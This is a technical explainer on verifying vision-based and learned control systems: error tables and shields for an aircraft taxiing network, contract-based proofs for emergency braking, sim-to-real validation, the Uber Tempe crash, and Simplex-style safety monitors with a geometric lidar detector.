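The error that starts the worked example occurs mainly in dark images. When the aircraft was centred and straight, TaxiNet got both estimates right in 964 bright images and wrongly output "left" for the heading in 44. In dark images, it got both right in 499 cases and made that error in 621.

Watson and colleagues then calculated the risk of violating either requirement over 40 steps, with lighting that could change halfway through. The aircraft had at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight, and they assumed the worst about the remaining 10%.

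| Lighting in steps 1–20 | Lighting in steps 21–40 | Risk of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Mixed | Mixed | 30.7% |

The last row uses a single error table for all images, as the 2023 study did. This is equivalent to choosing bright or dark at random at every step, although real lighting doesn't switch back and forth between images. The resulting risk estimate is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the risk in the dark. An engineer who saw only this estimate would not know that the system performs far better by day.

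With separate tables, engineers can also analyse longer journeys without knowing the lighting in advance. If the risk in each 20-step stretch is at most ε, and that bound still holds for the range of likely positions at the end of the stretch, the risk over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. Watson and colleagues proved that both conditions hold in bright light for ε = 1%, which limits the risk over ten stretches to 9.6%. For any sequence of bright and dark stretches, they needed ε = 30.6%, which gives a bound of 52% after two stretches.

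This approach only works if someone lists the relevant conditions and collects enough images of each. Skid marks and bad weather can also obscure a centre line, and an error table made in dry weather doesn't show how TaxiNet performs in rain.

Another option is to keep the network in the analysis and model the camera, either mathematically or with a second trained network. Watson and colleagues point out that realistic sensors are hard to model. One test case in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses TinyTaxiNet, a smaller network for the same task, with a controller that calculates a continuous steering angle instead of choosing between three commands.

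### Deriving the contract for the network

An error table gives the risk for one particular network. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues instead worked out what any network would have to do to keep the aircraft safe. They replaced TaxiNet with outputs that could take any value at any time. A program then searched the controller and the simplified physics for every sequence of outputs that could end in a violation. The remaining sequences form the *weakest assumption*, the least demanding condition on the network's outputs that still guarantees safety.

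This contract is much less strict than a demand for correct estimates. In the simplest version, with three offset bands and three heading bands, the network has nine possible outputs. When the aircraft is centred and straight, all nine are acceptable, because no single command can cause a violation from there. When the aircraft is right of the line and heading right, three outputs are acceptable:

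- right of the line, heading right (the correct output)
- right of the line, heading straight
- centred, heading right

The last two are wrong, but they still make the controller turn left. Developers can test a network against such rules one image at a time and might train it to avoid only the errors that matter.

The contract also stays small. In the version with nine outputs, it has 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and physics together. With 303 possible outputs, it has 301 states, compared with 92,709. The program took 82 seconds to derive this larger contract.

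Testing whether an output is acceptable requires the aircraft's true position, which is known for labelled test images but not during operation. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore derived a stricter contract that refers only to the sequence of outputs, which a run-time monitor can check. Using a model checker, they confirmed that the monitored system never violates either requirement, no matter how bad the network is.

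In the model, this is possible because each output determines a command, and each command determines the next position. The monitor can therefore calculate the aircraft's position from its starting point and the commands since then. On a real taxiway, wind and imprecise steering would soon make this calculation inaccurate, and the guarantee would no longer apply. The monitor removes the network from the trusted base, but makes the guarantee depend heavily on the physics model.

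It would also interrupt the aircraft often. Using TaxiNet's measured error rates, the researchers found that the chance of an unacceptable output approaches 100% as the journey gets longer. That chance rises much more slowly with a more accurate version of the network.

### Sets of possible positions

A less drastic approach makes the network's uncertainty part of its output. *Conformal prediction* replaces the single estimate with a set of possible positions. Engineers run the network on calibration images with known positions and record the score it gives each true position. They then choose a cut-off that the true position passes in, for example, 95% of the images. For a new image, the set contains every position whose score passes the cut-off. If new images come from the same source as the calibration images, the set contains the true position with at least 95% probability. This holds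 even for a poor network, though its sets will be larger.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, combined such sets with a *shield*, a run-time monitor that permits a command only if it is safe enough for every position in the set. They tested it on a small wheeled robot on a simulated taxiway, with 5,500 images for training, calibration and testing. The shield generally made failures less likely, but when the sets were large, often no command was safe enough for every position, and the robot got stuck. With 95% sets, the robot completed more runs than with a shield that used only the network's single estimate. With 99% or 99.5% sets, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer.

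The 95% guarantee covers a single image. On average, one set in twenty may miss the true position, and the researchers did not prove a bound on the risk over a whole run. The guarantee also depends on where the calibration images were taken. The researchers took theirs at random positions on the taxiway, but a robot controlled by a shield does not visit positions at random. If it spends more time in places where the network does badly, the sets will miss the true position more often than promised.

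Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, distinguish this problem from a more serious form of distribution shift. A change in steering affects which positions the aircraft visits but not the error rates at each position, so an error table with a separate row for each true position remains valid. Nightfall is more serious because it changes the error rates themselves.

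To allow for uncertainty in the error rates, Scarbro and Mangal replace each rate with a confidence interval. Their shield uses the history of outputs and commands to track how likely each position is, for all error rates within the intervals at once. It permits a command only if the command is safe with at least a chosen probability for every one of those rates. If that probability is 95% per step, the guarantee for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, though the actual probability of staying safe can be higher.

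In simulations with TaxiNet's measured error rates, 25.5% of 20-step runs failed with the interval shield and 21.5% got stuck. With a simpler shield that used single error rates, 35.5% failed and 15.5% got stuck. Another comparison used error rates from the simulated robot, with each shield at its safest setting. The conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs, got stuck in 85.5% and completed 2%, while the interval shield failed in 32% and completed 22%. None of these results would be acceptable for an aircraft, and they suggest that a shield cannot make up for a network that is wrong this often.

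The intervals account for the limited number of images, but not for how well those images represent the conditions the aircraft will meet. With 11,108 images, a 95% confidence interval for TaxiNet's overall heading accuracy runs from about 69% to 71%. This excludes both the 91% accuracy in bright images and the 54% in dark ones. Collecting more images in the same proportions would narrow the interval but not move it closer to either figure.

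### Testing an error model in a new environment

Before using a system somewhere new, engineers can check whether the old error model still fits. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method. Engineers first measure error rates in the original environment, with confidence intervals, and use a model checker to find the lowest probability of success that the intervals allow. Then they collect data in the new environment and calculate, for each state, the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. This gives a two-layer guarantee, such as "with 70% confidence, the system succeeds at least 58% of the time".

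They tested this on a simulated vehicle that must reach a target despite errors in its estimate of the target's location. In four tests with no change in the environment, the method gave 65% to 78% confidence that the old model still applied. In ten tests with a large change, the vehicle's success rate fell from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the confidence was zero every time. The researchers left out smaller changes because they could not be sure whether the old model covered them. The results do not show whether the method would detect a gradual decline, as when a camera lens slowly gets dirty.

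Wider intervals are more likely to include the error rates in a new environment, but they weaken the guarantee. In the tests where the environment didn't change, every run succeeded, but the model checker could guarantee a success rate of only 58%.

Peper and colleagues summarize the whole system with the median confidence across all states, because states with little data would otherwise dominate the result. But the median can stay high when the error rates have changed in almost half the states, possibly including those near the edge of a taxiway. Their formal guarantee for new environments applies to a more cautious version, which uses the lowest confidence of any state. Both versions need data with known true positions from the new environment. An airline could collect such data before using the system at another airport, but not when fog arrives while an aircraft is taxiing.

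## Emergency braking: combining proofs and tests when one sensor has no guarantee

TaxiNet was the aircraft's only source of position, so no other sensor could correct its errors. A car usually has several sensors, and the makers of the ones that do not use machine learning may guarantee their accuracy. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) analyses an emergency braking system with two such sensors, a radar and a laser, plus a camera that relies on machine learning and has no guarantee. The system must keep the car more than 5 metres behind the car ahead. The paper's tool, also called ScenicProver, combines proofs, tests and assumptions about the components into one guarantee for the whole car. So far, the car exists only in a simulator.

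### Outvoting the camera

The radar measures the distance to the car ahead to within 0.1 metres if that car is at least 1.8 metres wide. Its reading may be too high if the vehicle is narrower. The laser is equally accurate in clear air, but rain or snow can block the beam and make the laser's reading too low. The system takes the median, or middle value, of the radar, laser and camera readings.

The median of three numbers lies between any two of them. If the radar and the laser are both within 0.1 metres of the true distance, so is the median, no matter what the camera outputs. Suppose the true distance is 20 metres, the laser reads 19.9 and the radar 20.1. The median is then 19.9 if the camera reads 3 metres and 20.1 if it reads 200. In dry weather behind a wide car, the camera is therefore outside the trusted base, and engineers can retrain it without redoing this part of the argument.

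When the vehicle is behind a motorcycle in rain, the radar may read too high and the laser too low. The median is then the camera's reading, so the system relies on its opaque component when both other sensors have failed.

### The chain of contracts

Each component has a contract, and Vin and colleagues support each contract with a different kind of evidence. They wrote the proofs in Lean, a proof assistant.

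| Component | Contract | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Accurate to 0.1 m if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide | Assumed |
| Laser | Accurate to 0.1 m without rain or snow | Assumed |
| Camera | None | None |
| Median filter | Outputs the middle reading | Proved |
| All perception, dry weather and wide car | Accurate to 0.1 m | Proved from the contracts above |
| All perception, other conditions | Accurate to 0.1 m | Tested |
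| Speedometer | Exact | Assumed |
| Controller | Brakes fully if the measured distance is below a danger threshold | Proved |
| Brakes | Full braking reduces speed by 0.9 m/s per time step until the car stops | Assumed, with 99% probability |

The danger threshold depends on the car's speed and includes an extra 0.1 metres for sensor error. If the car is too close for its speed, the measured distance is at most 0.1 metres too high, so it is still below the threshold and the controller brakes. The car then slows from its top speed of 5.4 metres per second to a standstill in six time steps. Another Lean proof shows that it stops with more than 5 metres to spare. This proof was difficult because no algorithm can settle every question in the kind of arithmetic it uses.

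The guarantee also requires that neither car exceeds 5.4 metres per second (about 19 km/h), that the rear car starts at rest with enough room, and that the car ahead brakes no harder than 0.9 metres per second per step. It therefore covers slow traffic, but not cases where the car ahead stops abruptly because it has hit something.

Writing the proofs by hand took the researchers a long time. For a second case study, about a drone, they used the AI programming tool Claude Code, which wrote proofs of similar complexity in a few minutes. They do not have to trust Claude Code, because Lean checks the proofs and ScenicProver derives the theorem statements directly from the contracts.

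### Adding up the chances of failure

If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, they fail with probabilities of at most 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂. The chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of these. Both therefore hold with a probability of at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1

This is true even if the two failures tend to occur together. In the braking study, the perception contract holds with a probability of at least 95.59% and the brakes' contract with a probability of at least 99%, so the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. The proved contracts hold with a probability of 100%, so they don't lower this bound.

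Long chains of contracts lose reliability quickly. Ten contracts at 99% guarantee only 90% for the whole system, because each can add one percentage point of failures. This is close to the 90.4% chance that all ten would hold if they were independent. To guarantee 99.9% for the system, the ten contracts must average 99.99%. The system's guarantee also cannot exceed that of its least reliable contract. Even with a perfect camera, the guarantee for the braking system could not exceed 99%, because of the assumption about the brakes.

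Test results also come with a confidence level, because a lucky series of runs can make a system look better than it is. At 99.9% confidence, the testing method produces a false bound at most once in a thousand uses. Vin and colleagues multiply the confidence levels for perception and brakes, 0.999 × 0.999, to get 99.8% for the whole car. This requires the two pieces of evidence to be statistically independent, but adding the two 0.1% chances of a false bound gives at most 0.2%, which supports the same 99.8% without assuming independence. Errors that affect all the evidence at once are a bigger concern, because neither calculation covers them. For example, if a simulator makes every road too dry, the results of all tests that use it will overestimate the car's safety.

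### What tests cost and what a proof saves

The formula for failure-free road tests also applies to simulated runs. To show 99.9% reliability with 99.9% confidence, engineers need this many runs without a failure:

n ≥ ln(0.001)/ln(0.999) ≈ 6,905

A single failure raises the requirement to about 9,200 runs. Each run in the braking study took about seven seconds, so 6,905 runs would take more than 13 hours on the same computer.

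A proof for some of the conditions reduces this cost. Before each run, ScenicProver randomly chooses the weather and the width of the car ahead. If the weather is dry and the car is wide, the proof already covers the case, so the tool counts it as a success without simulating it. This happens in about 35% of cases, and all the computing time goes to the other 65%. In those, perception met its contract with a probability of at least 93.34%. The bound for perception as a whole is roughly the weighted average:

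0.35 × 100% + 0.65 × 93.34% ≈ 95.7%

The exact figure is 95.59%, because slightly less than 35% of the cases drawn were covered. The method saves time only if the tool can check at the start of a run whether the proof applies. If it could start raining halfway through, the tool would have to simulate the run to check.

The drone in the second study must stay at least 1 metre from a wall and from the floor. It has two ways to measure its position: satellite navigation, and a system that combines camera images with motion sensors. Both have guaranteed accuracy if satellite reception is good and the wind is below 6 metres per second. Vin and colleagues gave each analysis eight hours of computing time:

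| Study | Proof for guaranteed conditions | Simulations | Cases covered by proof | Failures | Guaranteed reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | No | 4,153 | 0 | 220 | 91.55% |
| Braking | Yes | 4,177 | 2,152 | 197 | 94.59% |
| Drone | No | 1,752 | 0 | 0 | 99.61% |
| Drone | Yes | 1,738 | 1,980 | 0 | 99.81% |

The proof covers more than half of the drone's cases, which halves the permitted failure rate from 0.39% to 0.19%. The drone never failed in simulation, so the improvement comes entirely from the larger number of cases.

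The braking result is harder to interpret because the analyses with and without the proof found different failure rates for perception. Skipping runs that are certain to pass saves computing time but doesn't change how often the system fails, so the two rates should be about the same. Excluding runs that the tool discarded as invalid, perception failed in 6.1% of cases without the proof and 3.6% with it, a difference much too large to be chance. If the rate had been 3.6% in both, the analysis without the proof would have guaranteed about 94.4%, almost as much as the 94.59% with it. Most of the reported gain therefore comes from the unexplained drop in failures, and little from the saved computing time.

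One possible explanation is that the simulated radar and laser distance readings are sometimes off by more than 0.1 metres, even in dry weather behind a wide car. The proof would still be valid, but one of its assumptions would be false in the simulator, so the 94.59% bound would have no basis.

However, the contract for perception is stricter than safety requires. A run counts as a failure if the measured distance is off by more than 0.1 metres at any moment, even if the car ahead is far away. Readings that are too low count too, though they only make the car brake early. As with TaxiNet, engineers could look for the weakest contract that still keeps the car safe. Fewer harmless errors would then count as failures, so the same car would get a higher bound, but the proof connecting perception to braking would have to change.

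### A camera without images

The braking study simulates its "camera" by taking the true distance and adding a small random error drawn from a bell curve. It uses no neural network or images. The study therefore shows how to build an argument around an unreliable sensor, but provides no evidence about any real one.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. They warn that testing a planner with idealised detections does not reveal how it copes with realistic perception errors. A real network may fail in the same conditions that disable other sensors. Heavy rain, for example, can block the laser and blur the camera image. Taking the median protects against one bad sensor but not two that are wrong in the same direction. Engineers could make the simulated camera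 more realistic by using measured error rates, like those for TaxiNet, with separate rates for rain.

Many cars also lack a third sensor, so there is no majority when the two they have disagree. Today's emergency braking systems mostly use radar and cameras, according to MathWorks' *Autonomous Emergency Braking with Sensor Fusion*. The drone in the second study also has only two position sensors, and its controller uses whichever reading puts the drone closer to the wall or the floor. If at least one sensor is accurate, the drone never overestimates its distance by more than the permitted error. A car could also use the shorter distance, but it would brake needlessly whenever either sensor gave too low a reading.

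### From the simulator to the road

Vin and colleagues state that their test-based guarantees apply to the simulated system, and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two ways this gap can mislead engineers. A simulator that doesn't reveal real failures gives them false confidence. A simulator with unrealistic faults causes false alarms, so engineers spend time fixing problems the real car doesn't have.

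*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) measured both kinds of error with a real self-driving car. The researchers built a detailed virtual copy of a California test track from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs. In the simulator, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road and hesitated partway. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. They then repeated selected cases on the real track with a dummy pedestrian.

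Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were safe on the track. Of those that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were unsafe on the track, and in at least one the car hit the dummy. The simulator was therefore useful for finding dangerous situations, but it missed some even though it reproduced that track in detail. The researchers chose these cases deliberately, so the percentages do not show how often the simulator would be wrong in ordinary traffic.

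Track tests are expensive, so engineers have looked for cheaper checks. Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021), in *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, search recordings of real driving for scenes that match a simulated failure, then check whether the failure also occurs with the real sensor data. This can expose false alarms, but it helps less against false confidence because the search starts from failures already found in simulation.

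*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) estimates the gap between a simple mathematical model of a robot and a detailed simulator. For many positions and commands, the researchers measure how far the robot's average next position in the simulator differs from the model's prediction. From these measurements, they calculate a limit on the difference for all positions and design a controller that tolerates differences up to that limit. An earlier controller, which ignored random variation in the simulator, hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. The new method provides a probabilistic guarantee for the simulator, but the researchers still have to assume that the simulator is close to reality.

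*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) reports that neural controllers that passed statistical checks in simulation also worked reliably on physical robots, even under severe disturbances. The paper leaves stronger links between those checks and real-world guarantees to future work.

The problem remains even when a complete proof replaces the tests. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car with a neural controller never collides with neighbouring cars on a motorway, no matter how long the trip. That guarantee is much stronger than one of 94.59%, but it holds only within a mathematical model of the motorway.

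### How close the bounds come to real requirements

As with TaxiNet in bright and dark images, reliability depends on how often each situation occurs. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) defines the probability of failure per scenario as an average over the situations a car will meet, weighted by how often each occurs in real use. If every journey took place in rain or behind narrow vehicles, the guarantee for the braking system would fall from 94.59% to 92.34%. If every journey were in dry weather behind wide cars, it would rise to 99%, the limit set by the brakes. The published 94.59% applies only to the mix of weather and traffic that Vin and colleagues programmed into the simulator.

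Even at the drone's 99.81%, about one flight in 540 could fail. Comparing such figures with road safety requires converting failures per run into deaths per mile. American drivers cover about 92 million miles per death. Suppose a car needs its emergency brakes once every thousand miles and every failure is fatal. To match human drivers, the brakes must fail less than once in 92,000 uses. Showing this with 99.9% confidence would take about 630,000 failure-free simulations, or 51 days at the speed of the braking study. A hundred computers could finish in half a day. It is much harder to show that the simulator misses fewer than one real failure per 92,000 uses.

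Engineers would need 6.9 billion failure-free simulations to show a failure rate of one in a billion runs, which is on the scale of aviation's strictest requirements. At the speed of the drone study, those simulations would take one computer about 3,600 years.

Proofs can greatly reduce these numbers if they cover nearly all cases, but a proof for 35% of cases saves only about a third of the runs. If a proof covered 99.9% of cases, 6,905 failure-free runs in the remaining 0.1% would bound the overall failure rate at one in a million. But the assumptions behind the proof would have to be just as reliable. Vin and colleagues treat the radar and laser guarantees as certain. If a real radar broke its guarantee in one run out of 10,000, the rule for combining contracts would add that to the permitted failure rate, making it about a hundred times higher than one in a million.

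## Self-driving cars: a simple backup for a learned obstacle detector

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and had ample room to stop. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records how the software interpreted her from moment to moment.

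### What the software did in Tempe

The car was travelling at 44 mph, or about 20 metres per second. It had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
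| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Developers usually leave classification to a trained network, so the changing labels were probably the fault of an opaque component. What happened to the labels afterwards followed rules that the NTSB could state in plain English:

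- When an object's classification changed, the software ignored its record of where the object had been.
- It assumed that an unknown object would stay where it was.
- It generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.
- It did not expect pedestrians to cross the road away from a crossing. It could predict such a path only from their movement, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

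Each time her label changed, the rules therefore discarded the evidence that she was walking towards the car's lane, even though the system tracked her until the crash and had the information it needed to predict her path. An engineer could have found this fault by reading the rules and asking what would happen if the labels kept changing. Test driving had not exposed it, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

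The braking rules made things worse. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second, a rule Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It could not, so the car sounded an alert, planned a gentle slowdown, and hit her at 39 mph. Even without the delay, the car could not have reached its maximum braking of 7 m/s² before impact, because Uber let the software increase braking by at most 5 m/s² each second, which meant reaching the maximum took 1.4 seconds.

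The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and because the brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming perfect sensors. Its emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. It would have started braking only 1.4 seconds before impact, too late to stop, but slowing the car would usually have given her time to get out of the way.

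That left the human operator as the main backup. She was looking down, towards her phone, for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The software did not alert her when it began to hold back the brakes, and the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors.

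Uber then changed the readable parts. The software now kept an object's history when its label changed, and braked without the delay, even if braking could only make a collision less severe. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. When Uber replayed the sensor data, the new software classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The new version contained other changes, so the replay does not show how much each change helped.

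### The Simplex architecture

Uber's car had a backup, but nothing ensured that the backup would take over in time to prevent a crash. The *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, is designed to ensure this. It combines two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw 2008).

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they can't verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change any item. A simple check then tests whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct no matter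 how faulty the fast program is.

A car's monitor can't check a steering command in this way, because nobody has a quick test for good driving. Sha's solution is to check something easier, namely whether the backup could still cope afterwards:

1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. If the fallback could keep the system safe from that state, the command goes ahead, even if the monitor can't tell whether it is a good one.
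4. If not, the monitor rejects the command and the fallback takes over.

The learned part may therefore act only while the fallback can still keep the system safe. The taxiing robot's shields follow a similar principle, but they block individual commands instead of switching to another controller.

Aviation used this kind of design before neural networks were common in control. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one that uses the 747's control laws, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within conditions the simpler one can handle. Sha also describes autopilots certified to level A that take commands from guidance software certified only to level C.

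The arrangement depends on three conditions. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part or the monitor. The simple part must run on time and work correctly despite every kind of fault the designers have planned for.

### How early the monitor must act

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the simplest fallback is to brake. If the car is moving at speed v, the brakes respond after a delay L and the car then slows at a constant rate a, it needs a distance of

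d = vL + v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the stopping distance is 4 + 33.3 metres, or about 37 metres. While the obstacle is farther away than that, the network may change lanes or accelerate, as long as the monitor recalculates the distance for the new speed. At 37 metres the monitor must brake, because the car could not stop in time if it braked later. If the monitor checks the road only ten times a second, it must allow another 2 metres for the distance the car covers between checks.

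The threshold depends heavily on the assumed braking rate and delay. It rises from 37 to 71 metres on a slippery road where the car can slow at only 3 m/s². Adding Uber's one-second delay to the original example raises it to 57 metres.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built the architecture into two real machines. One was a rod balanced upright on the end of a rotating arm. A network with 769 parameters kept it balanced, with a conventional controller as the fallback. The researchers calculated a region of angles and speeds from which the fallback could bring the rod back upright. The monitor reduced the rod's state to one number, which was 0 when the rod was perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region. The fallback took over at 1 and returned control to the network only when the number dropped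 below 0.1, which prevented repeated switching between the two controllers. After a strong push, the network began to lose control of the rod and the fallback recovered it.

The monitor also checked that the network's commands arrived on time. The slowest took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. The researchers left out the prediction in step 2 of Sha's scheme, so the monitor checked only the current state. A single bad command could therefore carry the rod out of the recoverable region before the next check. They never saw this happen, and they estimated the region cautiously, but they can't rule it out without the prediction.

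The other machine was a small rover that drove along a corridor. Its monitor used lidar to measure the distance to the nearest obstacle. As the rover got closer, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it. The researchers drove the rover at a wall at its top speed of about 3 m/s to confirm that it stopped in time. They also threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds.

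To simulate a cyberattack, the researchers doubled the network's speed commands, raising the maximum from 1 m/s to 2 m/s. The rover began to weave, and the monitor slowed it whenever it came too close to a wall, but it reached the end of the corridor without crashing. The test also showed that the rover's protection at the sides depended partly on the untrusted network behaving as expected. Because the corridor was only about two metres wide, the researchers had made the safety zones at the sides small to prevent needless stops. They considered this safe because the network could not command more than 1 m/s, but the attack removed that limit.

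### A detector that engineers can analyse

Sensors on the pendulum measure its angles directly, but a car's monitor has to detect obstacles first. If it relies on the same network as the rest of the car, it will miss any obstacle the network misses. A guard inside the network, like the one that rejected some of TaxiNet's images, helps only if there are detectable signs inside the network when it makes a mistake.

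In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) therefore gave the monitor a separate obstacle detector with no learned parts. They had looked at four fatal crashes of cars under automated control, each covered by a published investigation report. In three, the system failed to detect something large in the car's path, such as a truck. The fourth was the Tempe crash.

The backup detector finds where the car can't drive, without classifying what is in the way. This is enough to avoid a collision, whether the obstacle is a pedestrian, a bicycle or a wall. The car also doesn't need to see another car hidden behind a wall, as long as it avoids the wall. As in the emergency braking study, only overestimates of the distance to an obstacle are dangerous, so the method needs a firm limit on them.

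The detector is an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering. A lidar sends out a stack of laser beams at different angles, and the algorithm works upwards from the lowest beam. The line between two neighbouring points where beams land is nearly level on a flat road and nearly vertical on the back of a car. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair of points to the next, the algorithm marks the upper point as part of an obstacle. Because each step is simple geometry, Bansal and colleagues could prove which obstacles it detects. It always detects an upright obstacle hit by two beams, and one beam is enough if the slope is steep enough. The beams spread out with distance, so the guarantee requires taller obstacles further away. With the lidar used by Waymo's cars, the required height stays below half a metre out to the sensor's range of 75 metres.

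The proof requires lidar beams to return from the first solid thing they hit, which may not happen with very reflective, dark or transparent surfaces. An obstacle 75 metres away must be at least 17 centimetres wide. At least one beam must also hit the road in front of the obstacle, so the main lidar can't cover the first 6.7 metres around the car. The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the road, but not the safety layer's later steps, which filter out noise and draw boundaries around obstacles.

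Weather matters most, because haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth, by the researchers' rule of thumb. With the same delay and braking as before, the stopping formula gives a top speed of 29 m/s (104 km/h) for a lidar range of 75 metres. Haze would reduce the range to 7.5 metres and the top speed to 8.4 m/s (30 km/h). In dense fog the range would be 75 centimetres, so no beam would reach the road and the detector would not work at all. The car would also need a reliable way to detect fog, which Bansal and colleagues leave to other research.

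The researchers tested the detector on 16 clear-weather recordings from Waymo's public dataset. These contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, and an automatic comparison accepted the detector's results for 7,402 of them. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a single vehicle that the detector had split into two boxes, so they counted no misses. The 3/F rule would put the miss rate below 0.04% if the obstacles were independent, but the same vehicle appears in many frames, so there are far fewer than 7,565 independent cases.

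In a simulator, the researchers connected the detector to Apollo, an open-source driving system, and deleted the obstacle ahead from Apollo's own detections. They varied the starting speed from 5 to 40 m/s and the distance from 10 to 100 metres. For this setup, the proof guaranteed a safe stop at speeds up to 17.7 m/s. Below that speed, the results were identical to those of a car that braked from the start of the run. Above it, the car with the deleted obstacle crashed more often.

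That speed limit implies that the detector is guaranteed to detect the back of a parked car only within about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres. The limit is also based on a delay of just 0.01 seconds. With the 0.2-second delay from the earlier example, it would fall to 16.4 m/s.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that stand still or move away, which excludes the woman in Tempe. She was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 28 metres away. If a monitor had triggered braking at that moment, with the same delay and braking as in the earlier example, the car would have hit her at about 22 mph instead of 39. The risk check in Perception Simplex also accounts for where a moving object could go, so it might have triggered braking earlier, but no proof covers that case.

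### Letting the safety layer use learned outputs

Because the geometric detector has no lane information, it may trigger braking for a parked car that is close to the road ahead but not in the way. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) lets the two layers exchange information to reduce such stops.

In one direction, the safety layer sends the learned planner the location of the missed obstacle and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the safety check and otherwise brakes. This can't weaken the guarantee, because the safety layer has either checked or issued every command the car carries out.

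In the other direction, the safety layer uses the learned system's estimate of the lane markings. It brakes fully for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for those in neighbouring lanes, and ignores the rest. Using a learned output this way is riskier, and according to the paper, the safety standards for road vehicles (ISO 26262) and aviation software (DO-178C) do not allow a safety layer to use unverifiable learned outputs. The researchers argue that it is acceptable if the output neither feeds into the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. If the network misses an obstacle but gets the lanes right, the car is still as safe as before.

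If both the lane estimate and the obstacle detection are wrong, the new version is less safe than Perception Simplex. Suppose a lane error has a 50% chance of making the planner do something dangerous and a 50% chance of making the safety layer fail, and a missed obstacle has a 50% chance of making the planner do something dangerous. With both errors present, the chance of danger is 75% without a safety layer, 50% with Perception Simplex and 62.5% with the new version. The researchers consider this acceptable because neither version guarantees safety when the lanes are wrong, and a car with bad lane estimates is in danger anyway.

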